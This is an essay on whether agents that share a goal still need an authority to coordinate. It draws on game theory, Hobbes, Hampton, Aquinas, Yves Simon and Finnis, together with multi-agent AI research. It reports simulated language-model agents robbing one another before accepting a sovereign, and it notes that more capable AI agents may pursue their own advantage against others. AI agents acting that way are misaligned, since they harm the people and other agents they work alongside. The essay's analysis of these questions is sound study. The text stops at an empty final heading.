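# Whether Shared Goals Are Enough for Coordination or an Authority Is Needed

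## What it means to share a goal, to coordinate and to be directed

Agents coordinate when their actions fit together to produce a result. An agent here is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a computer program. Agents often fail to coordinate because they want different things, but agents that want exactly the same thing can also get in each other's way. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists disagree about what such agents need besides the common goal, particularly whether they need an authority whose decisions they follow.

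The smallest case has two agents and two jobs. Both agents want both jobs done, each can do only one, and neither can see what the other picks. They succeed if agent A takes job 1 and B takes job 2, or the other way round. If each picks at random, two of the four equally likely combinations work, so the pair succeeds half the time.

Larger groups do much worse. With n agents and n jobs there are nⁿ possible combinations of choices, and n! of them put one agent on each job, so random choice succeeds with probability n!/nⁿ. That is 22% for three agents, 9.4% for four and 0.036% for ten. Ten agents that kept choosing again at random would need about 2,756 rounds on average to fill every job. These figures count only complete success, and ten agents choosing at random still cover about 6.5 of the ten jobs on average, so how much the failure matters depends on whether the goal needs every job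 done.

Biasing the coin does not help. If each agent independently takes job 1 with probability p, they choose different jobs with probability 2p(1−p), which is at most one half, reached at p = ½. A deterministic rule does even worse when the agents are alike. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) describes two robots choosing between charging bays that hold one robot each. Identical robots in a symmetric position make identical decisions, so they drive to the same bay every time.

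In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026) study the same situation under the name "XOR game", in which both players receive 1 if their actions differ and 0 otherwise. Each agent draws a random number and broadcasts it, and all agents then apply one fixed rule, such as giving job 1 to the agent with the highest number. Two numbers of k random bits tie with probability 1/2ᵏ, so with ten bits the chance of a clash is less than one in a thousand. In their trials, agents trained with such a number succeeded every time in the two-player and three-player games, while the deterministic methods they compared succeeded only about half the time with two players. However, agents that had practised in pairs with three actions failed when a third player joined. The broadcast gives the agents a difference that they can all see, without changing their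 goal.

Similar agents find it easier to match each other, as drivers do when they keep to one side of the road, but harder to divide work. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*. They asked people and 16 large language models open questions, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet, and rewarded them for giving either the same answer as an unseen partner or a different one. When the reward was for matching, copies of one model gave the same answer 72% of the time, against 31% for people. When the reward was for differing, the copies still gave the same answer 27% of the time, against 3.5% for people. Two players picking letters at random would match only 3.8% of the time, so the models did far worse than chance. The models improved when the researchers told them to write out a long list of answers and then pick one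 at random.

### Conflict of interest and failure to coordinate

The two-job case differs from the prisoner's dilemma in a way that determines which remedies make sense. Suppose two fishers, A and B, share a lake, and each can hold back or overfish. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
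| **A overfishes** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by overfishing and 2 by holding back. If B overfishes, A gets 1 by overfishing and 0 by holding back. Overfishing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same holds for B, so neither fisher is in doubt about what to do. Both overfish and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had held back.

The two-job case looks like this:

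| | B takes job 1 | B takes job 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes job 1** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **A takes job 2** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Here both players receive the same payoff in every cell, so they have no conflict of interest. Game theorists call this a common-payoff game. It is also a coordination problem, a situation in which each agent's best action depends on what the others do and more than one combination of actions would work. The prisoner's dilemma is not a coordination problem in this sense, because each fisher's best action is the same whatever the other does.

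The two games have different remedies. A fine of 2 for overfishing turns the 3s in the first table into 1s and the 1s into −1s, so holding back becomes the better choice for both agents. A fine of 2 on each agent for a clash turns the zeros in the second table into −2s but leaves both agents as unsure as before. If, instead of a fine, A learns from a message what B is about to do, A still overfishes in the lake game, but in the two-job game A solves the problem by taking the other job.

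*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls the first kind of failure conflict and the second miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, but conflict may get worse because more capable agents can also pursue their own advantage more effectively. Many real situations mix the two. Two self-driving cars on one road might each gain a few seconds from risky overtaking, but a crash would be so much worse for both that their interests are close to identical.

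### Shared objectives, similar goals and instructed goals

Agents share an objective, in the strict sense, when they all rank outcomes the same way, so that whenever A prefers outcome x to outcome y, B does too. Hammond and colleagues distinguish this from merely symmetric goals. Two people who each want to win a prize that only one can have would describe their goals in the same words, but A's best outcome is B's worst. Two members of a team that wins or loses the prize together do share an objective. Agents that each want their own survival have symmetric goals, like the rivals for the prize. So do the two fishers, since each wants as much fish as possible for himself, and the outcome that gives A a payoff of 3 gives B nothing.

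Agents who rank outcomes identically can still disagree about which risks to take, so a common-payoff game requires slightly more than a shared ranking. Suppose A values the worst, middle and best outcomes at 0, 1 and 10, and B values them at 0, 9 and 10. Both value an even chance of the best or the worst at 5, so A would give up the middle outcome for that gamble and B would not.

People seldom fully share an objective. Hammond and colleagues note that two players on a sports team both want to win the match, but each may also care who scores the winning point. Software agents can come closer, because designers can write the same goal into each one. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines agents built on large language models (LLMs) as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The model repeatedly chooses an action, such as a web search, and uses the result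 to choose the next. A multi-agent system consists of several such agents working together.

Designers, however, write an instructed goal, one that someone has told the agents to pursue, and the agents may in fact pursue something else. Anthropic describes a mild case in its research product, where a lead agent divides a question among subagents. Early versions of the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. All three had the same topic but interpreted it differently, and how they divided the work was a matter of luck. Anthropic responded by having the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. Anthropic is describing its own product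 and does not report how often such errors occurred, but the case is an example of the two-job problem in working software.

### What an authority can supply

An authority can help a group by supplying a decision, enforcement or information.

A decision settles which of several workable arrangements the group will use. In the two-job case, a dispatcher tells A to take job 1 and B to take job 2. The dispatcher needs no special knowledge of the jobs and no power to punish. Once both agents have heard the instruction, each does best by following it as long as the other does.

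Enforcement means making members comply by threat or penalty. The fishers need it because each knows which arrangement would be better for both but still gains by departing from it. The same problem arises with Hobbes's covenants, agreements in which at least one party is trusted to perform later. In other cases, agents need information. If job 2 needs a ladder and only the dispatcher knows that B has one, a noticeboard with that fact on it would serve the agents as well as the dispatcher would, without anyone giving orders.

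Philosophers distinguish between theoretical and practical authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) treats a doctor's diagnosis, an example of theoretical authority, as a reason to believe something, and a practical authority's directive as a reason to do something. Many theorists add that obeying means doing the act because the authority has directed it. An earlier version of the entry also distinguishes authority from mere power, which works entirely through threats and offers.

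The same office often decides, informs and enforces, so an argument for one of these services is easily mistaken for an argument for another. The organisation theorist Herbert Simon gives the example of a fire crew, in which the officer, not the individual fireman, chooses between a two-inch hose and an extinguisher. The officer's order conveys both a decision and his expertise. In politics, James Madison's remark that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary" treats government as enforcement, a restraint on bad conduct. *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government* (Kavka 2009) rejects Madison's conclusion. Whether good people need government depends partly on whether they would still need someone to decide for them or inform them.

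### Authority in the broad sense and the director

Simon (1946), in *The Proverbs of Administration*, says that a subordinate accepts authority whenever he lets another's decision guide his behaviour, "irrespective of his own judgment as to the merits of that decision". This definition allows a subordinate to have more than one boss. For example, an officer who follows the accounting department's rules for ordering supplies is under that department's authority when ordering, and under someone else's in other matters.

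In the broad sense, an authority is any person, body or procedure whose decision the members follow even if they would have decided differently. A majority vote qualifies if the losers go along with it, as does a coin toss that both agents have agreed to respect. The philosopher Yves Simon (not Herbert Simon) also uses the word broadly. A director is a narrower kind of authority, a designated member who tells the others what to do. The economist Rantakari means a director when he contrasts authority in *Simon Says?* with decentralised coordination. In his account, a superior processes all the relevant information and issues instructions, which the subordinates follow without further evaluation.

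The same two arrangements exist among AI agents. An orchestrator directs the other agents in a multi-agent system by dividing the work, assigning it and combining the results, as Anthropic's lead agent does. A self-organising team has no orchestrator, so its agents divide the work themselves. In the coding teams studied in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), for example, agents claimed their own tasks and exchanged messages with teammates.

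The claim that every group needs an authority is modest if an agreed coin toss counts as one, and strong if an authority must be somebody who gives orders. Evidence that a team works well without an orchestrator counts against only the strong claim.

### The possible answers

Four answers are open to someone who asks what agents with a shared objective still need.

- Nothing: the goal alone suffices, at least for agents that reason well enough. A defender of this view has to explain how two agents choosing blind could beat one half.
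- A convention or a shared way of reasoning. A convention is a regularity that people follow because they expect the others to follow it and prefer to match them, for example that the older agent takes job 1. A focal point, an option that stands out, can do similar work when no convention exists. Team reasoning means asking "what should we do?" and then doing one's part, instead of asking what to do given the others' likely choices.
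- Communication or a protocol, meaning rules fixed in advance for who may act, when, and what they must report to whom. Messages work best when they create common knowledge: everyone knows the content, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.
- An authority, in the broad sense or in the form of a director.

Conventions can also do harm when agents follow different ones. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The experimenters created the mismatch deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often one would arise by itself. It does show that two agents with the same goal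 can fail to coordinate because they follow different rules, even if each rule works well among agents who all follow it.

The answers sometimes overlap. Hammond and colleagues observe that agents with the same preferences can coordinate if one announces its intended action and the rest act accordingly, since the speaker has no reason to lie and the others have no reason to deviate. In the two-job case, A might say "I am taking job 1" or "you take job 2". B does the same thing either way, but the first sentence is a report about A and the second is an order to B, so the success could be credited to either communication or authority.

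Someone must also speak first. If both agents announce at once that they are taking job 1, they still have not divided the jobs. Patil and colleagues prove more generally that identical players who share random bits solve the n-job problem with exactly the probability that they agree on an order in which to act. Choosing a director is a similar problem. Agents with nothing to tell them apart cannot pick one of themselves by any fixed rule, so they need a random draw, a difference they can all see, or a choice made from outside the group.

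## Hobbes on covenants, the sovereign, and bees and ants

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the best-known argument that people need an authority with the power to punish them. He published *Leviathan* in 1651, just after the English civil war, which he blamed on a widespread belief that the King, the Lords and the Commons each held part of the sovereign power. Most of his argument concerns people whose interests conflict. A second, much shorter argument is directly relevant to agents with a shared objective, because it concerns people who face a common enemy and still obstruct one another.

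### Why the first to perform has no assurance

In chapter 13, *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, Hobbes starts from the claim that people are roughly equal. The weakest person can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining with allies, so nobody is safe alone. Equal ability also gives people equal hope of getting what they want. When two people want a thing that only one of them can have, each wants it for himself, so they have no shared goal and become enemies.

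Hobbes argues that people quarrel out of competition and distrust, and that distrust draws in even those who would rather live quietly. Someone who plants a field can expect others to join forces and take it, and because some people enjoy conquest for its own sake, striking first is safer than waiting. People also fight for reputation, over a word, a smile or a different opinion. The result is a war of every man against every man, which lasts, even when no one is fighting, as long as people know that others are willing to fight and have no assurance to the contrary. Hobbes compares it to bad weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower.

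In chapter 14, *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, Hobbes describes a way out that people can find by reasoning. Each person should give up the right to do whatever he likes, provided that the others do so too. Hobbes thinks nobody is bound to do this alone, because anyone who did would make himself prey. People therefore need agreements, and in many agreements one party has to act before the other.

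Suppose farmer A agrees to help with B's harvest this week, and B agrees to help with A's next week. Each loses 1 by helping and gains 3 from being helped, so each gets 2 if both keep the agreement. Once A has helped, B gets 2 by returning the help and 3 by staying at home. If B cares only about this exchange, he stays at home and leaves A with −1. A can foresee this and doesn't help, so both get nothing. AI agents that cannot check each other's promises are in a similar position.

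Hobbes says that the first party to perform a covenant "does but betray himself to his enemy", because words are too weak to restrain ambition, avarice and anger. He considers whether pride in keeping one's word, or fear of God or other people, could strengthen a promise. He thinks such pride is too rare to rely on and fear is more dependable. An oath appeals to the fear of God, but Hobbes holds that it adds nothing to the obligation. Most people fear one another more than God, but before there is a government they can discover who is stronger only by fighting. This is the background to his famous line in chapter 17, *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, that "covenants, without the sword, are but words".

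Hobbes also says, in chapter 15, that the punishment must be greater than the benefit people expect from breaking their covenant. B saves 1 by staying at home, so a penalty of more than 1 is enough if it is certain. If the authorities catch only half of all offenders, the penalty has to be more than 2. With a penalty this large, B returns the help, A can count on it, and nobody has to carry out the punishment.

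The same chapter contains a reply to "the fool", who claims that breaking a covenant is reasonable whenever it benefits the breaker. Hobbes answers that in a state of war everyone depends on allies, and a known cheat can stay in an alliance only through the other members' mistakes, which he cannot count on. This weakens the case for a sovereign to enforce covenants. Suppose that B would lose a later exchange worth 2 if he cheated A, and that this exchange would otherwise take place with probability p. B gains 1 by cheating and expects to lose 2p, so he does better to return A's help whenever p is above one half. A then has some assurance that B will do so, even without a sovereign. Hobbes can still say that greed and anger stop people from making this calculation, but in that case the sovereign is mainly a remedy for passion and short-sightedness.

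It also matters how much conflict the state of nature contains. Long's Harvard undergraduate thesis, *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019), cites the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who thinks the stag hunt models the social contract better than the prisoner's dilemma does. In Long's version, two hunters get 4 each if both stay at their posts and catch a deer. If one leaves to catch a hare, he gets 3 and the other gets 0, and if both leave, each gets 1. A hunter whose partner will stay with probability p gets 4p on average by staying and 1 + 2p by leaving, so he should stay if p is above one half. Nobody gains by deserting a reliable partner, so the hunt breaks up only if a hunter fears that his partner will leave. Even here, a promise to stay is weak evidence that a hunter will do so, because one who plans to leave still gets 3 rather than 1 if his partner stays, and so would make the same promise.

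### How authorising a sovereign is meant to help

Hobbes's solution is for every person to covenant with every other to give up the right to govern himself to one man or one assembly, on condition that the others do the same. In chapter 16, he compares a representative to an actor whose words and actions belong to the people who authorized him. A subject who disobeys the sovereign is therefore opposing decisions that he has already accepted as his own. The sovereign can also use everyone's combined strength, and fear of that strength makes individuals obey.

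The sovereign is not a party to the covenant and so cannot break it. Those who voted for someone else must accept the majority's choice or remain in a state of war with the rest. In chapter 18, *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, Hobbes gives the sovereign the right to judge what peace and defence require, settle disputes, make the rules of property, command the army and decide which doctrines people may teach. The sovereign therefore both decides and enforces, and Hobbes insists that the two are inseparable. A sovereign who gave away control of the armed forces would keep his right to judge "in vain", since no one would carry out his judgments.

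The agreement that creates the sovereign is itself a covenant, made when there is no sovereign to enforce it. If covenants without the sword are only words, the founding covenant seems to be only words too. The philosopher Jean Hampton later argued that creating the sovereign is largely a coordination problem, which would remove much of this difficulty.

### Bees and ants

Hobbes raises an objection to his own view in chapter 17. Bees and ants, which Aristotle counted among the political animals, live together peacefully although no one directs them and they cannot tell each other what would serve the common benefit, so people might be able to do the same. Hobbes replies with six differences between these insects and people. The right-hand column of the table describes what would happen to each difference among people or other reasoning agents that fully shared an objective.

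| How people differ from bees and ants, according to Hobbes | With a shared objective |
|---|---|
| People compete for honour and dignity, which leads to envy, hatred and war. | Disappears |
| People's private good differs from the common good, and they enjoy only what sets them above others. | Disappears |
| Many people think themselves wiser than those who govern, and try to reform things in different directions. | Remains |
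| People can use words to make good look evil and evil look good. | Partly remains |
| People resent an injury (a wrong) as distinct from mere damage, and when comfortable they like to show off their wisdom and control their rulers. | Mostly disappears |
| Bees and ants agree by nature, but people agree only by covenant. | Partly remains |

If all members share the same goals, the rivalry for honour and the gap between private and common good disappear by definition. An agent that wanted to outrank its colleagues, even if this made the result worse, would not rank outcomes as they do. Most resentment would disappear too, since no member would be pursuing an advantage at another's expense.

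People who share a goal can still disagree about how to reach it. Hobbes says that bees see no fault in how their common business is managed. He therefore attributes their peace partly to their common good and partly to their having no opinions to quarrel over.

Agents who share an objective may also still mislead each other. If A is convinced that B's plan will fail, A may exaggerate its dangers to win B over, because both care about the result. Such agents need no covenant to make them want the same end, but they still have to settle on a plan. Hobbes gives the common power two tasks, "to keep them in awe, and to direct their actions to the common benefit". A shared objective removes most of the need for awe, but not the need for direction.

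Hobbes gives almost the same list in his earlier *De Cive*, first published in Latin in 1642. He adds there that the animals have only consent, which he describes as many wills directed at one object, whereas civil government needs one will. Consent in this sense is very close to a shared objective, and Hobbes denies that it is enough for people.

### A multitude with a common enemy

Hobbes's clearest statement on the point comes in chapter 17, shortly before the passage on bees and ants. He writes that a multitude, however large, can expect no defence if its members act on their particular judgments and appetites. Because they disagree about how best to use their forces, they "do not help but hinder one another". Their opposition reduces their strength to nothing, and a very few people who agree together can easily defeat them. He adds that when there is no common enemy, they make war on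 each other for their particular interests.

People whose interests conflict fight each other once their common enemy has gone, but conflicting judgments make people fail while the enemy is still attacking, even though they all want to repel him. This second failure can happen even if nobody is selfish, dishonest or afraid of betrayal.

Two commanders, A and B, illustrate the point. They care only about whether their town survives a siege. A thinks the town has an 80% chance if both defend the wall and a 60% chance if both attack at the river. B thinks the reverse. Both are sure the town will fall if they divide their forces. Each cell gives A's estimate of the town's chances and then B's.

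| | B goes to the wall | B goes to the river |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes to the wall** | 80%, 60% | 0%, 0% |
| **A goes to the river** | 0%, 0% | 60%, 80% |

If each acts on his own judgment, A goes to the wall, B goes to the river and the town falls. Both commanders rank the outcomes identically, but they prefer opposite plans because their beliefs differ. Talking may end the dispute if their beliefs differ only because each has seen different evidence. If they still disagree after talking, they need some way to choose a plan.

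Hobbes makes the same argument in *De Cive*, but there he moves quickly from differences in judgment to conflicts of interest. He says that people who gather for self-defence and cannot agree on the means will hinder each other, and that even those who agree on one action will later fall out through different opinions or envy. He concludes that fear must restrain them, in case they disagree again when their private interest seems to differ from the common good. This conclusion addresses the problem of private interest but doesn't explain why people who differ only about the means would need to be afraid.

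### Whether divided judgment calls for a sword

A coin toss could save the town. Before the toss, each commander expects a 70% chance of success. If the coin picks the wall, B joins A without any threat, because he thinks the town has a 60% chance if he joins and none if he goes to the river alone. A vote with a third officer or an order from a general would work equally well. All of these are authorities in the broad sense, but none needs the threat of force.

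B has reason to refuse only if he thinks that acting alone gives the town a better chance than joining the agreed plan. He might, for example, think the wall has a 5% chance of saving the town and an attack by his own troops has a 10% chance. Guards could then stop him by force, which would help the town if he is wrong but harm it if he is right. Threatening to punish him would not work, because a commander who cares only about the town would accept a personal loss for the extra five percentage points. He would respond to a threat to weaken the town's defences, but he would not believe it from someone who also wants the town to survive. Threats work on real soldiers because they also care about their own lives, so their objectives are not fully shared.

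Hobbes describes ways to settle disputes without punishment. In chapter 5, he considers two people who disagree about a sum. Even the ablest people make mistakes, and an answer is not correct just because many people agree on it. There is no natural judge, so the two must agree to accept an arbitrator's reasoning, or they will come to blows or leave the matter undecided. In chapter 15, he applies this to people who are fully willing to obey the laws of nature. They may still disagree about what someone did or whether it was lawful, and they are as far from peace as ever until they promise to accept a third party's decision. Yves Simon and Kant each later argued that people of good will need an authority.

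The same chapter recommends drawing lots for things that people can neither divide nor use in common, either to decide who gets the thing or, if they take turns, who goes first. Hobbes counts being the first-born or the first to take possession as a kind of natural lot. In chapter 16, he says that an assembly can speak with one voice if the majority's voice counts as the voice of all. An assembly often cannot act if it is evenly split or if each member has a veto, and he thinks such vetoes are especially dangerous in war. He values these procedures because they produce a decision, even if it is not the wisest one.

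Hobbes could reply most directly with his remark in chapter 18 that judgment is held in vain without armed force. But that remark concerns laws about property, where the loser of a case gains by ignoring the verdict. It is a much weaker reply when the loser also wants the common plan to succeed. Hobbes could also say that people will dispute what the procedure decided, for example whether the vote was fair. This shows that someone must have the final say, but a referee can have it without being armed.

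Hobbes's best reply is that common ends do not last. He grants in chapter 17 that people governed by one judgment for a single battle or war can win it by their united effort. Afterwards, when they have no common enemy or disagree about who is an enemy, their different interests drive them back to war with each other. People also mistake their own interest for good judgment. In chapter 5 he says that those who demand that right reason should decide often want only their own reason to decide, like a card player who treats his longest suit as trumps. These are good reasons to want a permanent power over human beings, but they depend on conflicting interests. The argument from divided judgment alone supports only a decision procedure that everyone accepts.

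### Locke's judge and Hampton's reading

John Locke separated judging from enforcement more clearly than Hobbes did. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), he holds that people without government already live under a moral law that reason can discover, but each person judges his own case, and self-love makes him partial. Locke says they lack three things: a settled and known law, "a known and indifferent judge", and a power to back the judge's sentence and carry it out.

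Hobbes and Locke draw opposite conclusions from the lack of a judge. Locke objects that an absolute monarch's subjects remain in the state of nature in relation to him, since they have no one to appeal to against him. Hobbes had used nearly the same premise to defend absolute power. He argues in chapter 18 that if a monarch had made his subjects a promise and they accused him of breaking it, no judge could decide between them and the dispute would again be decided by force.

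Locke's judge has to be indifferent, meaning impartial, because the parties stand to gain from a biased verdict. The two commanders in the siege have the same objective and gain nothing from bias, so they could let either one of them decide. But the judge must still be known. If A accepts the general's decision and B accepts the bishop's, they may divide their forces even if both judges are fair.

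Hampton, in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986), finds a coordination problem in the creation of the sovereign itself. She thinks that the war in Hobbes's state of nature comes largely from short-sightedness, but she treats the choice of a ruler differently. Everyone would rather have some sovereign than none, although each may prefer a different candidate. With illustrative numbers for two people, her idea looks like this:

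| | B supports A's candidate | B supports B's candidate |
|---|---|---|
| **A supports A's candidate** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A supports B's candidate** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Game theorists call this a battle of the sexes, after a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. The siege has the same pattern, except that the commanders differ in their beliefs rather than their preferences. Once A expects B to support B's candidate, A does best by supporting that candidate too. No one has to keep a promise against his own interest, so the founding agreement can work without a sovereign to enforce it.

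Choosing is still hard without some procedure. In the game's one equilibrium that treats the two players alike, each supports his own candidate with probability 3/5. They then agree only 48% of the time and average 1.2 each, less than the 2 either would get by accepting the other's candidate. Hampton suggests that people could hold votes until one candidate stands out. Such a vote needs no army to enforce it, because it works by showing each person whom the others will support.

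Hampton's account also explains where the sovereign's power to punish comes from. A sovereign has only one person's strength and can punish a rebel only if enough other people obey the order to do so. They obey partly because they expect others to obey. Enforcement therefore depends on people having already coordinated, which makes it hard to hold that they can never coordinate without it. But Hampton's reading does not remove Hobbes's conflicts of interest. The game she describes does not fit someone who expects to do better by plundering his neighbours than by living under any sovereign.

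### Simulations of Hobbes's theory

Two projects have applied Hobbes's theory to software agents. Long used Q-learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error how much reward to expect from each action. His agents played the "Civilization Game", which he designed to resemble the state of nature. Standard Q-learning agents often fail to cooperate when defecting brings a short-term gain. Long added three mechanisms: agents accounted for how their opponents were learning, they voted by majority, and a sovereign changed their rewards. He reports that the modified agents learned to cooperate. Because he built the vote and the sovereign into the design, the result shows that such institutions can help learning agents, but not that agents would invent them.

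Dai, Zhang and colleagues, in *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), gave more freedom to agents built on large language models. Nine agents each started with two units of food and one of land, and each day they could farm, trade, donate or rob. If a victim resisted, the robber's chance of winning depended on the difference in their strength, with even odds between equals. Dai and colleagues instructed the agents to value survival, pleasure, peace and social status, all out of self-interest, and gave each a memory of its 30 most recent actions. They report that the agents robbed one another at first, but later accepted a single sovereign and then lived in peace.

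The simulation was designed so that an agent that often lost fights could submit to a stronger one in return for protection. This is closer to what Hobbes calls a commonwealth by acquisition, where people submit to someone who could destroy them, than to a covenant among equals. The match with Hobbes is also weaker evidence than it looks, because language models learn from human writing that includes Hobbes and many discussions of him, and the instructions already contained the desires for peace and status that figure in his theory.

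Neither simulation can show whether agents with a common end need a sovereign. Long mentions agents that act for a single user and so have identical interests, but each agent in his simulation maximised its own reward. In *Artificial Leviathan*, every successful robbery gave one agent exactly what another lost. When a sovereign brings peace to such agents, the whole effect may come from making theft or defection unprofitable, which agents with a shared objective would not need.

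A test of Hobbes's second argument would give every agent the same payoff but different estimates of which plan is best. It would compare a group with no procedure, a group that votes but cannot punish, and a group under a sovereign who can punish. If the voters did as well as the sovereign's subjects, the threat of punishment would have added nothing.

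## Why people who want the same thing might still need an authority

Hobbes based most of his case for authority on greed, pride and distrust. Other philosophers argue that even people who are good, intelligent and devoted to the same end would need someone, or some procedure, to decide for them.

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, begins *De Regno* (*On Kingship*) by arguing that whenever there is more than one way to pursue an end, something has to guide the pursuit. He gives the example of a ship, which would never reach port without a pilot because changing winds push it in different directions. People also pursue their ends in different ways, he argues, so they need a guide too.

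The example does not yet show that anyone needs a king, because Aquinas says that each person has his own reason to guide him and would need no other guide if he lived alone. But people have to live in groups, because they have reason and hands instead of the fur, teeth and claws of other animals, and nobody can work out and make everything he needs by himself. Aquinas holds that a group whose members each looked after their own interests would fall apart unless something also looked after the common good.

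Even people who share a goal have a problem when there are several ways to reach it. The pull of private interests seems not to be a problem for them, although the philosopher Yves Simon later found a version of it that arises among people with a common goal.

In the *Summa Theologiae*, Aquinas asks whether one person would have governed another if humanity had never sinned. He answers that nobody would have been a slave, but someone would still have directed free people towards the common good, because people left to themselves pursue different things. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz claimed that even a society of angels would need law, a thought experiment that the legal scholar Lukina traces back to Aquinas's discussions. Aquinas and Raz disagreed about what law is, but both thought it would have a role in coordinating even morally perfect beings.

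Aquinas and James Madison could both be right, though Madison's claim that angels would need no government seems to contradict Aquinas. Madison had restraint in mind, while Aquinas was writing about direction. Angels might need an authority to direct them even if they don't need one to restrain them. Kavka finds Madison's idea among Marxists, who expect the state to wither away as people change, and among libertarians, who think government exists only to stop people from violating each other's rights. Both groups are also thinking of restraint.

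### Yves Simon's argument from several means

Yves Simon, a French Catholic philosopher who taught in the United States, gave the fullest account of why people might need an authority when there are several ways to reach a shared goal. He asks what would happen in a society made up entirely of clever and virtuous people. He thinks such a society is possible, since a husband and wife can form one. His argument has six steps.

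1. A group that acts together needs unity of action, and something has to cause it. If the husband spends the summer at the seashore and the wife spends it in the hills, their common life stops for the summer.
2. Unity of action depends on unity of judgment. All the members have to accept one course as the course to follow.
3. Unity of judgment can come about in only two ways. Either all the members think that they should act in a certain way, which is unanimity, or they all follow one judgment whatever they themselves prefer, which is authority.
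4. Unanimity has a steady cause only if a single means serves the common end. Good and well-informed people will then settle on that means, and anyone who dissents lacks good will, intelligence or information.
5. If several means serve the end, people can prefer different ones without any fault in their intentions or their judgment. They will agree only by chance.
6. A group may badly need unity of action in such a case. It then needs authority, and it would need it even if its members had no defects.

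His clearest example is which side of the road to drive on. Order and safety require all drivers to keep to the same side, but either side would work, so one of the two rules has to become binding whatever each driver prefers.

Simon calls authority "substitutional" when it makes up for a deficiency, as a parent's authority over a young child does. He calls it "essential" when even capable, well-meaning people would need it. The six steps are meant to show that authority has at least one essential function.

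Simon thinks it makes little difference to reaching a decision whether a leader or a majority makes the deciding judgment, so the reasons for having an authority do not show that a group needs a director. An assembly that must be unanimous reaches a decision only when its members happen to agree, while one that decides by majority and has some way to avoid ties normally reaches one. He considers this difference far greater than the difference between majority rule and a single ruler. A ruler, too, can fail to decide, or can change his policy with his moods.

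Chance is an unreliable way for people to reach agreement. If the n members of a family each pick one of m equally good holidays at random, without talking, the probability that they all pick the same one is 1/mⁿ⁻¹. For a family of four, that is 12.5% with two options, 3.7% with three and 0.1% with ten.

Members of a real family can talk to each other. If none of them has a preference, one can suggest the hills and the others can agree without giving up any opinion. Simon would have to call this unanimity. Authority in his sense is involved when some of them still prefer the seashore but go to the hills anyway, or when the group is too large for everyone to talk, such as all the drivers in a country.

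The drivers are a purer example of a shared goal than the couple's holiday. If one spouse simply enjoys the sea more, the couple do not fully share a goal. They share one only if, like the two commanders in the siege, they want the same result and disagree about how to get it. Simon's argument applies whether people disagree about the goal or only about how to reach it.

Simon had earlier made a stronger claim. In a 1940 booklet, he argued that nobody can prove a practical judgment, such as that a threatened nation should go to war now, and he inferred that unanimity in practical matters is always precarious. The philosopher Jacques Maritain objected the following year that two perfectly intelligent, informed and virtuous people in the same circumstances should be led to the same judgment by their desire for the right end, even though neither can prove it. Simon accepted the objection for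 cases where only one means will serve, and called his old view a serious error. If a nation can be saved only by fighting, its good and well-informed citizens should agree to fight, and authority is needed only because some citizens are not good or not well informed. After this correction, his case depends entirely on the claim that there are several genuine means, which some of his opponents denied.

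### Whether better knowledge would leave only one right means

Simon attributes this denial to "scientific anarchism", a current of thought he dates to the early nineteenth century. Its supporters held that several courses of action look equally suitable only because people know too little. With full knowledge, people would see that one course is right, and all honest people would choose it. On this view, authority is a blind way of ending an uncertainty that science will one day remove.

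Simon replies that a family has only one suitable holiday when its circumstances limit it. A poor family may have to stay at home, one in bad health may have to go to the hills to recover before winter, and a restless one may have to avoid the seashore, where restless people tend to sleep badly. A rich, healthy and calm family can choose home, the hills or the seashore. The number of workable means therefore grows with wealth, health and strength. Knowledge rules out options that only seemed to work, but an enlightened society would still have more real options than an ignorant one, and so more need of authority to choose among them.

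This answers the claim that only one means would work, but not the weaker claim that one would work best. A healthy family can survive any of the three holidays and still benefit most from one. If all its members ranked the outcomes identically and knew every consequence, they would all pick that one. To rule this out, Simon needs cases in which two means are exactly equal or cannot be ranked by any common measure. Driving on the left, for example, is exactly as safe as driving on the right if everyone complies, and studying roads further would not show that one is correct.

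In practice, plans are more often nearly equal than exactly equal. Suppose one plan has an 81% chance of success and another has an 80% chance, and telling them apart would take a month. A group that has to act tonight is better off choosing either plan now. Authority would be useful here, but by Simon's own definition it would be substitutional, because it would be making up for a lack of knowledge.

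The legal philosopher John Finnis gave the argument a wider audience in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). He too holds that a group can choose among ways of coordinating only by unanimity or by authority. He similarly argues that intelligent and dedicated people may need more regulation than dull or half-hearted people, because they come up with more projects, priorities and procedures for the group to choose among. Finnis allows that people could in principle reach unanimity by exchanging promises, but he thinks a whole political community cannot settle its questions that way.

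Finnis also explains who should have authority without claiming that rulers are especially wise. If nearly everyone will in fact go along with one person's decisions, that person can settle the community's coordination problems. Finnis takes this as a presumptive reason to treat the person's decisions as binding. On this view, obeying a ruler resembles supporting the candidate whom others support, as in Hampton's reading of Hobbes. People therefore have a reason to follow the authority they already have, even if they can think of a slightly better one.

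### Attending to the whole

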